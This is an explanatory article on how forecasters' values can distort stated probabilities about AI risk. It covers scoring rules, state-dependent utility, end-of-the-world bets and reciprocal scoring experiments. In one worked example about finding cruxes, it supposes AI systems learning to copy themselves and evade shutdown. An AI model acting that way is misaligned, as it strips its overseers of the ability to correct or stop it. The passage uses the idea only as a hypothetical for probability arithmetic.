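# Separating probabilities from values in forecasts about AI: elicitation methods and how well they have worked

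## How values can enter a stated probability

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take the form of a probability, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Governments, companies and charities use these probabilities when deciding what to regulate, build or fund. Forecasters usually care about the outcome, and some have spent years trying to bring it about or prevent it. This concern can influence the probabilities they give. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have developed methods for separating what forecasters believe from what they want, and researchers have tried several of these methods on AI forecasts.

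### Credence, value and expected value

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A value commitment is a view about what is good, bad or worth preventing, including how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. A decision depends on both, and the standard way to combine them is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

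Suppose a regulator can delay the release of an AI system by a year. The delay would forfeit 10 units of benefit but remove the chance of a serious accident. Delaying has a higher expected value than releasing now if the probability of the accident times the loss it would cause exceeds 10 units.

| Person | Credence in an accident | Loss if it happens | Expected loss without delay | Preferred policy |
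|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Delay |
| Ben | 2% | 200 | 4 | Release |
| Carla | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | Delay |
| Dev | 3% | 1,000 | 30 | Delay |

Two people who agree about the facts can still want different policies, and no forecast could settle their argument. People can also want the same policy even though their probabilities differ tenfold. Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, suggested that real disputes about AI may resemble the second case. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he suggested that people whose risk estimates differ by an order of magnitude might still agree on liability rules for AI systems.

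The table also shows why someone might misstate a probability. Ana favours delay at any probability above 1%, Ben only above 5%. If Ana's honest estimate is 2% but she thinks the regulator weighs losses as Ben does, she will expect to get the delay only by stating a higher figure, such as 6%. Listeners would then mistake a difference in values for a disagreement about the facts.

### Four routes from values to numbers

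Sometimes the question itself contains a value judgment. "Existential catastrophe" commonly means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is a factual matter, but whether humanity has lost its prospects depends partly on what a good future would contain, so two forecasters who expect exactly the same events can give different probabilities. In what people had said about AI risk, Karger's team found definitions ranging from annoyance with AI to human extinction. The team spent about six months writing its own definitions, with roughly three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A neutral outcome definition addresses this problem by describing an event that people can check without judging it good or bad, such as a fall in population of a given size. It comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding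 whether the event has happened. A definition based on population would miss some of the futures that people fear most, because those futures would not change the population figures.

Ana's 6% is an example of strategic reporting, in which a forecaster states a probability other than the one they believe, to warn or to reassure. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) illustrates the temptation with a team that exaggerates the acceleration of extreme weather to win support for a carbon tax. The paper proposes rewarding an explanation only if it makes its readers more accurate. Accuracy is measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. For example, a reader might move from 30% to 50% after reading an alarming explanation. If the event does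 not happen, the reader's score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 and the explanation receives −0.16. If the event happens, the reader's score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 and the explanation receives 0.24.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report their true credence. It cannot be calculated until the outcome is known, which is too late for a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues therefore propose reciprocal scoring for such questions. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and score each team on how closely it predicts the other's median forecast. This is meant to make working out the truth each team's best strategy, but it works only if each team believes the other is trying solely to find the truth. A team that expected the other to shade its forecasts upward would score best by predicting the shaded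 numbers.

Strategic reports can move in an unexpected direction. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and would lean toward lower risk, yet her estimate was about 15%. Karger thinks this shows that even very smart people handle small probabilities badly, so an odd estimate may not reflect the forecaster's values.

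A forecaster can also shade a number without meaning to influence an audience, because one error seems worse than the other. Failing to predict a deadly flood is worse than preparing for one that never comes, so a cautious forecaster states a higher probability of flooding. Psychologists call this sensitivity to asymmetric losses. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed participants a clear, objective representation of an event's probability. Participants judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral. The researchers attribute this result to asymmetric losses and argue that people's probability estimates have no built-in bias toward bad events.

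The effect also appears among professionals. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia. Each participant read the numerical probability of an impact and then chose a cell on a grid, with likelihood in the rows and severity in the columns. In the larger study, participants in Indonesia and Vietnam chose higher likelihood rows for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability. The difference was not statistically significant in Malaysia or the Philippines. The pilot found an effect in the Philippines but none in Indonesia. Participants' own ratings of severity gave more consistent results. In both studies and every country, the worse a participant thought an impact was, the likelier they rated it.

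Since the researchers supplied the probability, participants could not have been responding to different evidence about the weather, so the shift must have come when they turned the number into a category. One explanation is that some errors do more harm than others. Another is that severe events are rarer, so a given percentage is high compared with how often they usually occur. Whatever the cause, participants seem to have had little insight into the shift. When asked, only 17% to 32% in each country endorsed raising the likelihood category for a severe impact, and participants' descriptions of their own habits were unrelated to what they had done. Liefgreen and colleagues caution that they did not design the materials mainly to test self-knowledge. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that asking forecasters will reveal whether values have shaped their forecasts.

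The losses that influence a forecast may be the forecaster's own. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* gives a hypothetical table in which a forecaster loses 100 points for issuing the lowest warning before the most intense weather and 70 for issuing the highest before very mild weather. The public in the same example tolerates false alarms much better. Unless users specify their own losses, a forecaster may hedge to protect their reputation.

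Two methods address the problem that a forecaster may consider one kind of error worse than another. One is to pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, which replaces their own weighting of errors with a fixed one. This works only if the payment matters enough to compete with their other concerns. The other is to ask about likelihood and severity separately, so that Ana and Ben can each apply their own threshold to the same probability. Separate questions alone may not be enough, because many participants in the weather studies raised the likelihood even though they could report severity in its own column.

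Values can act even earlier, by influencing which evidence a person looks for and how hard they examine it. A forecaster may then honestly report a credence that came from a one-sided search. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer this as an explanation for why specialists and skilled generalists in a tournament on threats to humanity argued for four months without either side moving the other much. They suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence more freely when the risk of embarrassing feedback was lower. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

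The pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Karger himself gives an innocent reason for the pattern in the interview. An exponential curve and a flat line look much the same near the start, so people with very different views of the century may honestly expect similar things next year. Methods for countering selective search try to change what people look at. Blinding withholds information that could bias a forecaster or judge, such as who made a forecast. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to choose the questions and evidence that would test their disagreement. Reciprocal scoring may also help because it gives feedback within days.

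A panel can be one-sided because of who agrees to take part, even if every member is fair-minded. Neither scoring nor careful wording corrects for this. Three people with strong forecasting records told Karger they would not join the tournament because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts wrong. He also thought some of the most worried experts might have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

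Conditional forecasts and risk decomposition both split a number into parts. A conditional forecast is a probability or quantity given on the assumption that some stated condition holds. Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, however unlikely that is, and comparing the answer with a forecast for the world without it. Forecasters' hopes about whether politicians will adopt the policy then don't affect the answer. The policymaker still decides how much the reduction in risk is worth. Risk decomposition calculates an overall risk from the probabilities of separate steps, so a reader can see at which step two forecasters disagree and whether that step contains a value judgment.

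### What would show that a method worked

A method can address the right route and still fail. Four kinds of result count as evidence of success, and each leaves something open.

In a wording test, researchers describe the same event twice and change only the evaluative words, for instance by calling a population collapse "a disaster" in one version. If the answers stay the same, the wording did not affect them, but the forecaster could still be exaggerating equally in both.

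The accuracy test measures whether a method improves forecasts on questions that resolve. It is the hardest test to dispute, but also the hardest to apply to catastrophes. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said one in a million gets practically zero, though the two probabilities could justify very different policies. A method may also improve accuracy by getting forecasters to put in more effort, while their values still influence their forecasts.

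To test for independence, a researcher asks about values in a separate question and checks whether the answers vary independently of the probabilities. The weather studies did a version of this experimentally, varying severity while keeping the stated probability fixed. A correlation in a survey is harder to interpret because beliefs can also influence values. People who think disaster is likely may come to care more about preventing it. Similarly, participants in Karger's tournament who rated one threat to humanity high tended to rate the others high too. That could reflect a pessimistic temperament or a considered belief that the world is fragile, and Karger thinks the data cannot show which.

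Finally, a tracing test checks whether the remaining disagreement comes from named empirical claims. Suppose two people agree that catastrophe has a 20% chance if AI systems learn to copy themselves and evade shutdown, and a 1% chance otherwise. One gives that ability a 50% chance of appearing and the other gives it 5%. Their overall risks are then 10.5% and about 2%, and they differ only because of that one factual question. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change a person's view on a larger question. Karger and colleagues propose a score for finding good cruxes, which divides the gap between the average forecast if the claim proves true and the average if it proves false by the spread of opinion within each case. A high score means that the answer matters and that people largely agree once they have it.

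These tests exclude convergence because it can result from a shared value, from one group deferring to the other, or from a scoring system that rewards matching answers. Karger and colleagues say that agreement between teams under their own method may reflect shared misconceptions.

Lasting disagreement is equally weak evidence that values are still influencing the stated probabilities. For example, two people might put the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and 1%, then both see evidence that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 33% and the second to about 2%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 31 even though both have reasoned correctly.

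### Superforecasters and the Forecasting Research Institute

Many of the AI exercises compare subject experts with superforecasters, people with a measured record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified them using questions that resolved within a year or two, such as those about foreign elections, the price of gold and protests. Research supports the idea that superforecasters stay accurate on short-run questions. That research does not cover events many decades away, and most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A record of accuracy on short-run questions also does not show how a person's values would affect a forecast of human extinction.

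The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run most of these exercises. Karger runs it with Josh Rosenberg and Tetlock, who is its chief scientist. In its founding announcement, FRI said it would work on low-probability events and outcomes too distant to observe, and would use forecasting to map important disagreements.

FRI's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It first recommended $6,305,675 over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records a further $10,080,000, also over three years. Smaller grants included $150,000 for a project bringing together forecasters who disagree about AI risk and $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts. Coefficient Giving also funds work to reduce risks from advanced AI, so it has a value commitment on the subject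 FRI studies. It closed its dedicated forecasting fund on March 30, 2026, but still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

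## What scoring rules can and cannot separate in theory

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting applies only when a point of score, or a dollar of payment, matters equally to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. That may not be true for someone forecasting a catastrophe. When it isn't, the same reported probability can come from many different combinations of belief and value.

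### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let p be the forecaster's credence that an event will happen and r the probability they report. The Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 5% and 0.07 for reporting 20%. Small departures from the forecaster's belief add very little to the expected penalty. If organisers pay $100 minus $100 times the penalty, a forecaster who believes 5% and reports 1% expects to earn 16 cents less than by reporting 5%.

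The Brier score is one of many proper rules. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, show how to build one from any function g that curves upward. A forecaster who reports probability r receives g(r) + (1 − r)g′(r) if the event happens and g(r) − rg′(r) if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected payment is g(r) + (p − r)g′(r), which is the height at p of the line tangent to g at r. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so the forecaster maximizes the expected payment by reporting r = p.

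### When one outcome counts for more

Now suppose the forecaster gives a penalty w times as much weight in the world where the event happens as in the world where it does not. The quantity to minimise becomes wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Setting its derivative to zero gives wp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, and the best report is

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The forecaster reports the odds they believe multiplied by w. With a credence of 5%, a forecaster who thinks failing to warn is five times as bad as a false alarm has w = 5 and reports about 21%. A forecaster with the same credence who expects money to be worth a fifth as much after a catastrophe has w = 0.2 and reports about 1%.

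A different proper scoring rule would not help, because it leads to the same formula for r. Under Armantier and Treich's recipe, a higher report raises the payment at the rate (1 − r)g″(r) if the event happens and lowers it at the rate rg″(r) if it does not. Both rates contain the factor g″(r), so it cancels out of the forecaster's calculation.

Anyone who sees only the report has one equation with two unknowns. A report of 10% could come from any of these forecasters, among many others:

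| Weight on the world where the event happens (w) | Credence behind a report of 10% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 69% |

Dreading an event does not by itself distort a forecaster's report of its probability. A forecaster who desperately wants to prevent extinction would suffer the same loss from it whatever number they reported, so the loss does not affect which number is best to report. The weight differs from 1 only when an error or a payment matters more in one world than in the other.

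Whether larger payments help depends on what causes the weight. Suppose a forecaster would feel guilty about failing to warn, and avoiding that guilt is worth four times the payment at stake, so w = 5. If the organisers pay ten times as much, w falls to 1.4 and the report falls from 21% to about 7%. But if w = 0.2 because money will be worth a fifth as much after a catastrophe, the larger payment loses the same share of its value, so w doesn't change and the report stays at 1%.

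Larger payments also reduce the incentive to misreport in order to sway an audience. Under the $100 rule above, a forecaster who would pay 20 cents for each percentage point added to the published figure does best by overstating their credence by 10 points. Under a $10,000 rule, the same person would overstate it by 0.1 points. Prizes of the usual size therefore do little to prevent strategic reporting on questions that forecasters care about.

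### Stakes and state-dependent utility

The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that small payments avoid most of these problems, because a few dollars hardly change what the next dollar is worth. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, found that the expert's fortune, leaving the payments aside, must also be independent of the event. An extra $10 is worth more to a homeowner without flood insurance after a flood than after a dry year, so w is above 1 even for a tiny payment.

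Kadane and Winkler (1988) call this requirement the no-stakes condition in their fuller analysis, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. They compare lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways of eliciting a probability. All three recover the true credence if the expert's utility is linear in money, meaning an extra dollar is worth the same to the expert at any level of wealth. If utility is not linear, lotteries still work as long as the expert has no stake in the event, while scoring rules and notes also need payments close to zero. If the expert has both a stake and nonlinear utility, all three can give the wrong answer.

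Armantier and Treich tested how a financial stake in an event affects the probability people report, using dice so that the true probabilities were known. They recruited 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, and paid most of them by a quadratic (Brier-type) rule for judging 30 events with probabilities from 3% to 90%. The rule paid at most 4,000 CFA francs (about $9), except in one group that could earn ten times as much. Some participants would also receive a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred, and they reported significantly lower probabilities than participants without a bonus. The theory predicts this for people who dislike risk, because the bonus makes additional money less valuable to them if the event happens. Wishful or fearful thinking is an unlikely explanation, since people have no feelings about the sum of two dice. By the same theory,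 people should report higher probabilities for a disaster that would impoverish its survivors.

A report can even stop depending on the forecaster's belief. Suppose the forecaster can also bet on the event, at odds that return k dollars of profit for each dollar staked. Raising the report r is similar to betting, because it gains the forecaster money if the event happens and loses them money if it doesn't, at a rate of (1 − r)/r dollars gained for each dollar lost. A risk-averse forecaster who stakes part of their money will choose the report that makes the two rates equal, which is r = 1/(1 + k). At even odds, forecasters with a range of different credences will all report 50%, so the organisers learn the betting odds instead of the forecasters' opinions. Someone who forecasts AI progress can make a similar bet by trading shares in AI companies.

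How much a person values money can depend on which outcome occurs, as well as on their wealth. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adapts an example from a correspondence between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife would enjoy money more if he recovered. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If she values money equally in both cases, she must believe the chance of continued paralysis is 10%. If she values it twice as much when he recovers, she must believe the chance is 18%. Nobody can tell from her choices among bets which is right, because both combinations of beliefs and values predict the same choices. Tsakas shows that state-dependent utility makes the quadratic rule fail in the way the formula for r describes.

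Savage admitted in the letters that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along. For many purposes economists could live with it too. For example, an insurer can predict what the wife will buy without knowing her true credence. But a government needs to know her true credence if it wants to combine her probability with its own view of the losses.

Several researchers have tried to solve this by collecting other kinds of evidence. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derived beliefs and utilities together, but their method also requires knowing what the person would choose if the probabilities were stated hypothetical figures. Tsakas explains that the experiment designed by Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, assumes a limit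 on how much money can matter in each state and approaches the true credence only as payments grow without bound, so organisers must either spend enormous sums or make the payments imaginary.

Tsakas's own solution adds a second uncertain fact, called a proxy, which the person has no reason to care about once they know the main outcome. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial that gives him a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. The organisers ask his wife how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. They pay her for the first answer only if he recovers and for the second only if he does not. Money may be worth more to her in one case than in the other, but its value is fixed within each case, so she has no reason to misreport either probability.

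Say she answers 80% and 40%. The chance of getting the drug is 50%, so her probability that he recovers in the trial must be 25%, because 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 20% = 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives 10%, her credence that he would recover without the drug. The calculation depends on assumptions that we cannot check from her bets, including that she accepts the 50% figure and thinks the placebo makes no difference.

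A proxy might work for an AI catastrophe that left people able to collect and spend a payment. It fails for human extinction, because one of the two answers would earn a payment only after everyone had died.

### Extinction and prepaid bets

If a forecaster cares only about a payment due after the event, w is zero for extinction. The best report under the formula is then zero for every credence below 100%. Forecasters may still answer honestly out of conscience or to protect their reputation, but the payment gives them no reason to.

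Betting has the same problem, since a pessimist who turns out to be right cannot collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, avoided it by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Neither side has to pay after a catastrophe, so it doesn't matter what money would be worth then.

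The time the pessimist has to repay now matters instead. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar today, the deal is worth taking only if he puts the chance of doom above 50%. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% a year above inflation, the break-even chance falls to about 35%, and at 4% it falls to about 17%. At 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years anyway, so someone who saw no risk of doom could accept. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, Scott Sumner, another economist, asked how it differed from any other loan, and other readers pointed out that Caplan was also betting that Yudkowsky would be willing and able to repay.

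Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even harder to interpret. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one. He wrote that he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak to keep the world going, and that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of the probability. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive. Even if he was joking to some degree, Yudkowsky chose his side of the bet partly because of the outcome he wanted.

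The written terms also had to define the end of the world. Yudkowsky cared about whether humanity's potential resources in space would go to something of human value, which is a matter of judgment. The contract settled the bet with a simpler test. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if AI had taken permanent control and left some people alive.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Doubling in under four years implies a real interest rate of more than 19%. If Colburn could borrow elsewhere at 5% above inflation, he would expect to gain from the bet only if he put the chance of doom at roughly 39% or more. This bet is better evidence of belief than the first, but it still gives only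 a lower limit on Colburn's probability, and only if the money was his main reason for accepting.

Refusing to borrow or bet is weak evidence that someone doesn't truly expect doom, though Caplan argues that people who did would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Some pessimists have little use for extra money, and lenders want security. A pessimist who does borrow must either set aside enough to repay the debt, which leaves nothing extra to spend, or spend it all and risk ruin if the forecast is wrong.

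### Excusing the less harmful error

Forecasters sometimes bring up their values only after a forecast has failed. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which covers two decades of predictions by political experts, catalogues the ways they explained their mistakes. LeCompte's review of the same title lists seven. One is that the forecaster made the right mistake given the stakes. For example, an analyst who wrongly predicted a war might say that missing one would have been much worse.

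Tetlock built this defence into the scoring through value adjustments, which reduce the penalty for the kind of error a forecaster considers less harmful. He used them to compare "hedgehogs", experts who explain most things through one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many. Hedgehogs had been less accurate, partly because the extreme optimists and pessimists among them overestimated the chance of change. According to LeCompte, no logical correction removed the gap. Differences in values therefore do not fully explain the hedgehogs' lower accuracy as a group, although they could still have influenced any particular expert's probabilities.

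The formula for r shows why it matters when a forecaster declares w. If a forecaster reports 21% and later declares w = 5, the organisers can infer a credence of 5%. If the event does not happen, this correction cuts the Brier penalty from 0.043 to 0.0025. If it does happen, the correction would raise the penalty from 0.63 to 0.90, so a forecaster who waits for the outcome would do better not to mention w. Only requiring forecasters to declare w in advance can prevent this selective correction. Even then, the organisers cannot verify w directly. They could check whether events that the forecaster rated at 21% happened about 5% of the time, but the same pattern would appear if the forecaster had sincerely overestimated the risk.

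Probabilities are even harder to separate from values in yes-or-no warnings. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blamed US intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for wrongly reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. An agency can respond by warning more readily after a miss and less readily after a false alarm, without getting any better at telling danger from safety. Tetlock and Mellers imagine two analysts who are equally good at recognising unstable regimes but have different records because one hates misses and the other hates false alarms. On a chart of hits against false alarms, both would be on the same curve, and a more skilled analyst would be on a higher one. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to adopt accuracy measures that separate probability from value judgments in this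 way.

If a forecaster uses the same w on every question, a higher credence always produces a higher report, so their reports rank events in the same order as their credences. Researchers can then measure how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones without knowing w. But they can't tell whether someone who reports 10% believes 2% or 36%, and a regulator needs to know that. The assumption of a constant w also fails for a forecaster who feels more strongly about AI than about floods.

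### Scoring without an outcome

Some methods pay forecasters according to what other people say, so the organisers can pay them immediately. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% of them choose it and their predictions averaged 20%, its score is the logarithm of 30/20. The method rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they should expect it to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

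A related method, choice-matching, scores respondents partly on the predictions of others who gave the same answer. It assumes, among other things, that everyone starts with the same expectations about how common each opinion is. Methods of this kind can give people a reason to state their real opinion, but they cannot show whether that opinion came from evidence or wishful thinking.

Reciprocal scoring, in which teams predict each other's median forecast, also allows early payment. The prize does not depend on whether the catastrophe happens, so forecasters have no reason to discount it for the possibility that money will be useless. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory and reports a randomised test on short-run questions, in which the method did about as well as Brier scoring on the main measure of accuracy. Organisers later used the method for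 forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. Matching on any of these figures is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by switching alone. The three can therefore win with no work by all answering zero, or with little work by all answering 100 million.

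To remove the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster, say Anna, works in good faith and always makes the full effort. Bob and Charlie know that the group includes such a forecaster, though they need not know who it is. The prize must be large enough to justify the work, and all three must expect that anyone who does the work will reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, the only remaining equilibrium is for all three to report 500 million.

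The general model replaces the three options with a continuous choice. Let θ be the true answer, f the forecast, f̄ the average forecast and C(e) the cost of making an effort e. The forecaster's payoff is

U = −a(f − θ)² − b(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where a is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake and b is the size of the prize for matching the others. Effort buys a private estimate of θ that is right on average, and more effort makes it more precise. The best forecast is an average of what the forecaster believes about θ, weighted by a, and what they expect the others to say, weighted by b. If everyone's estimate is unbiased and everyone reports it, these two quantities are the same, and each forecaster simply reports their own estimate. A larger prize then buys more effort. In practice the organisers use the other team's median in place of the average, so that a few extreme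 answers have little influence.

Karger and colleagues identify four ways the method can fail. One is that forecasters may predict a bias they expect in the other team. To prevent this, the researchers propose recruiting people with strong track records, on the assumption that nobody would expect them to be biased. That assumption is reasonable for forecasts about elections and oil prices, but not for forecasts about extinction.

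A forecaster may also ignore useful private information, such as an article in a language that few people read, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. The problem is smaller when teams are large and share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. That chance would be higher if they all read the same things.

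The remaining dangers are laziness and collusion. Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness by choosing people who value their reputation with teammates, requiring visible contributions to discussion, and having judges score written explanations. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers and skip the work, so organisers should keep team membership anonymous, monitor how people reason, and compare each forecast with those of several teams or of randomly chosen team members.

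### When the whole panel shares the same values

None of these safeguards corrects a bias shared by the whole panel. The model assumes that private estimates are right on average, but if everyone has searched harder for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence, every estimate is too high by a similar amount. More effort makes the estimates more precise without reducing this bias, and the two teams will still agree and collect their prizes. The good-faith assumption does not help, because Anna can work as hard as anyone and have the same bias.

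A prize for matching doesn't remove deliberate shading either. Suppose the true answer is 5%, and half of each team want to publish 13% because they think a missed catastrophe is the worse error, while the other half would report 5%. If the prize carries nine times the weight of each forecaster's own preference, and everyone knows how the panel is divided, the cautious half will report 9.4% and the others 8.6%, leaving aside random errors in their estimates. The prize cuts the disagreement from 8 percentage points to less than 1, but the average is still 9%, as it would have been without the prize.

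A larger prize would bring the two halves closer together without moving the average. A Brier prize would pull both halves toward 5%, because the payment depends on whether the event happens, but nobody could pay it on a question about extinction. Recruiting people with opposite leanings could bring the average closer to the truth if the leanings cancelled out, but organisers cannot verify that they do.

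In their later work on existential risk, Karger and colleagues treat scores based on other people's forecasts as imperfect substitutes for scores based on outcomes. They would trust these substitutes only where the scores reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that organisers can observe. Comparisons with short-run outcomes could expose a panel that exaggerates every risk, but not one that exaggerates only the risk of extinction.

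## Experiments on paying for accuracy and on blinding

The theory of reciprocal scoring rests on the assumption that people paid to match others will try to find the truth. Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies but didn't measure participants' values in either. Better evidence about values comes from studies in which political scientists and economists paid Democrats and Republicans for accuracy on questions where party loyalty favours a particular answer.

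### Reciprocal scoring on short-run questions

In June 2021, Karger's team asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, participants gave a median (a value they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below) and four other percentiles to show how uncertain they were. The researchers had 1,284 participants after applying exclusion rules they had set in advance.

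They assigned these people at random to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people drawn at random would each win $100.

The researchers measured error as the squared difference between a participant's median and the outcome. They rescaled it so that zero is the control group's average error and one unit is that group's standard deviation. Lower scores are better. The typical control participant scored below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised the average.

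| Group | Participants | Median error, main measure | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both scored groups were significantly more accurate than the control group. They did not differ significantly from each other on the main measure, but the standard error in each group was about 0.05, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 0.1, which is half the benefit of scoring.

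On the second measure, which uses all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group. The difference may be due to how the measure was calculated. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, which penalises honest uncertainty. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, a forecaster who gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 as the five percentiles gets a penalty of 1,125. A forecaster with the same median who gave 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 gets only 135, even though the outcome fell outside that range. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so the reciprocal group may have known just as much but reported more uncertainty.

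Money alone does not explain the benefit of scoring, because all three groups had a chance at $100 prizes. The researchers asked the control group to answer naturally, as if chatting with friends. They told the other two groups about superforecasters and promised the winners a place in future competitions. Participants may have worked harder because of the challenge as well as the prize.

A prize for the top five is not a proper scoring rule, even when the organisers rank people by Brier score. Someone who forecasts much like everyone else will rarely finish in the top five of more than 400 participants. A participant who cares only about winning may therefore be more likely to win with an unusual forecast than with an honest one.

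The reciprocal group also had an advantage that forecasters of extinction would lack. The superforecasters whose answers it had to predict were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, which gave them a direct incentive to be accurate. On a question about 2100, neither group would have that incentive. The experiment also doesn't show how the method works when people badly want one answer to be true, since few participants can have cared how warm Sydney would be.

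### Reciprocal scoring on pandemic policies

The second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated the number again under each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and two combined several measures. Forecasters earned larger bonuses the closer their estimates were to the other team's medians.

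Forecasters had to assume that each policy took effect immediately, because the usual conditional question can produce misleading forecasts. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who was sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths "if the government mandates masks" than if it does not.

The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). Together, they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent none that year.

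Later research supports parts of this ranking. For example, the forecasters placed a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a study of 114 European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings had relatively little effect. The forecasters ranked stay-at-home orders first among single measures, but the evidence for these orders has been weaker than they expected. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states adopted.

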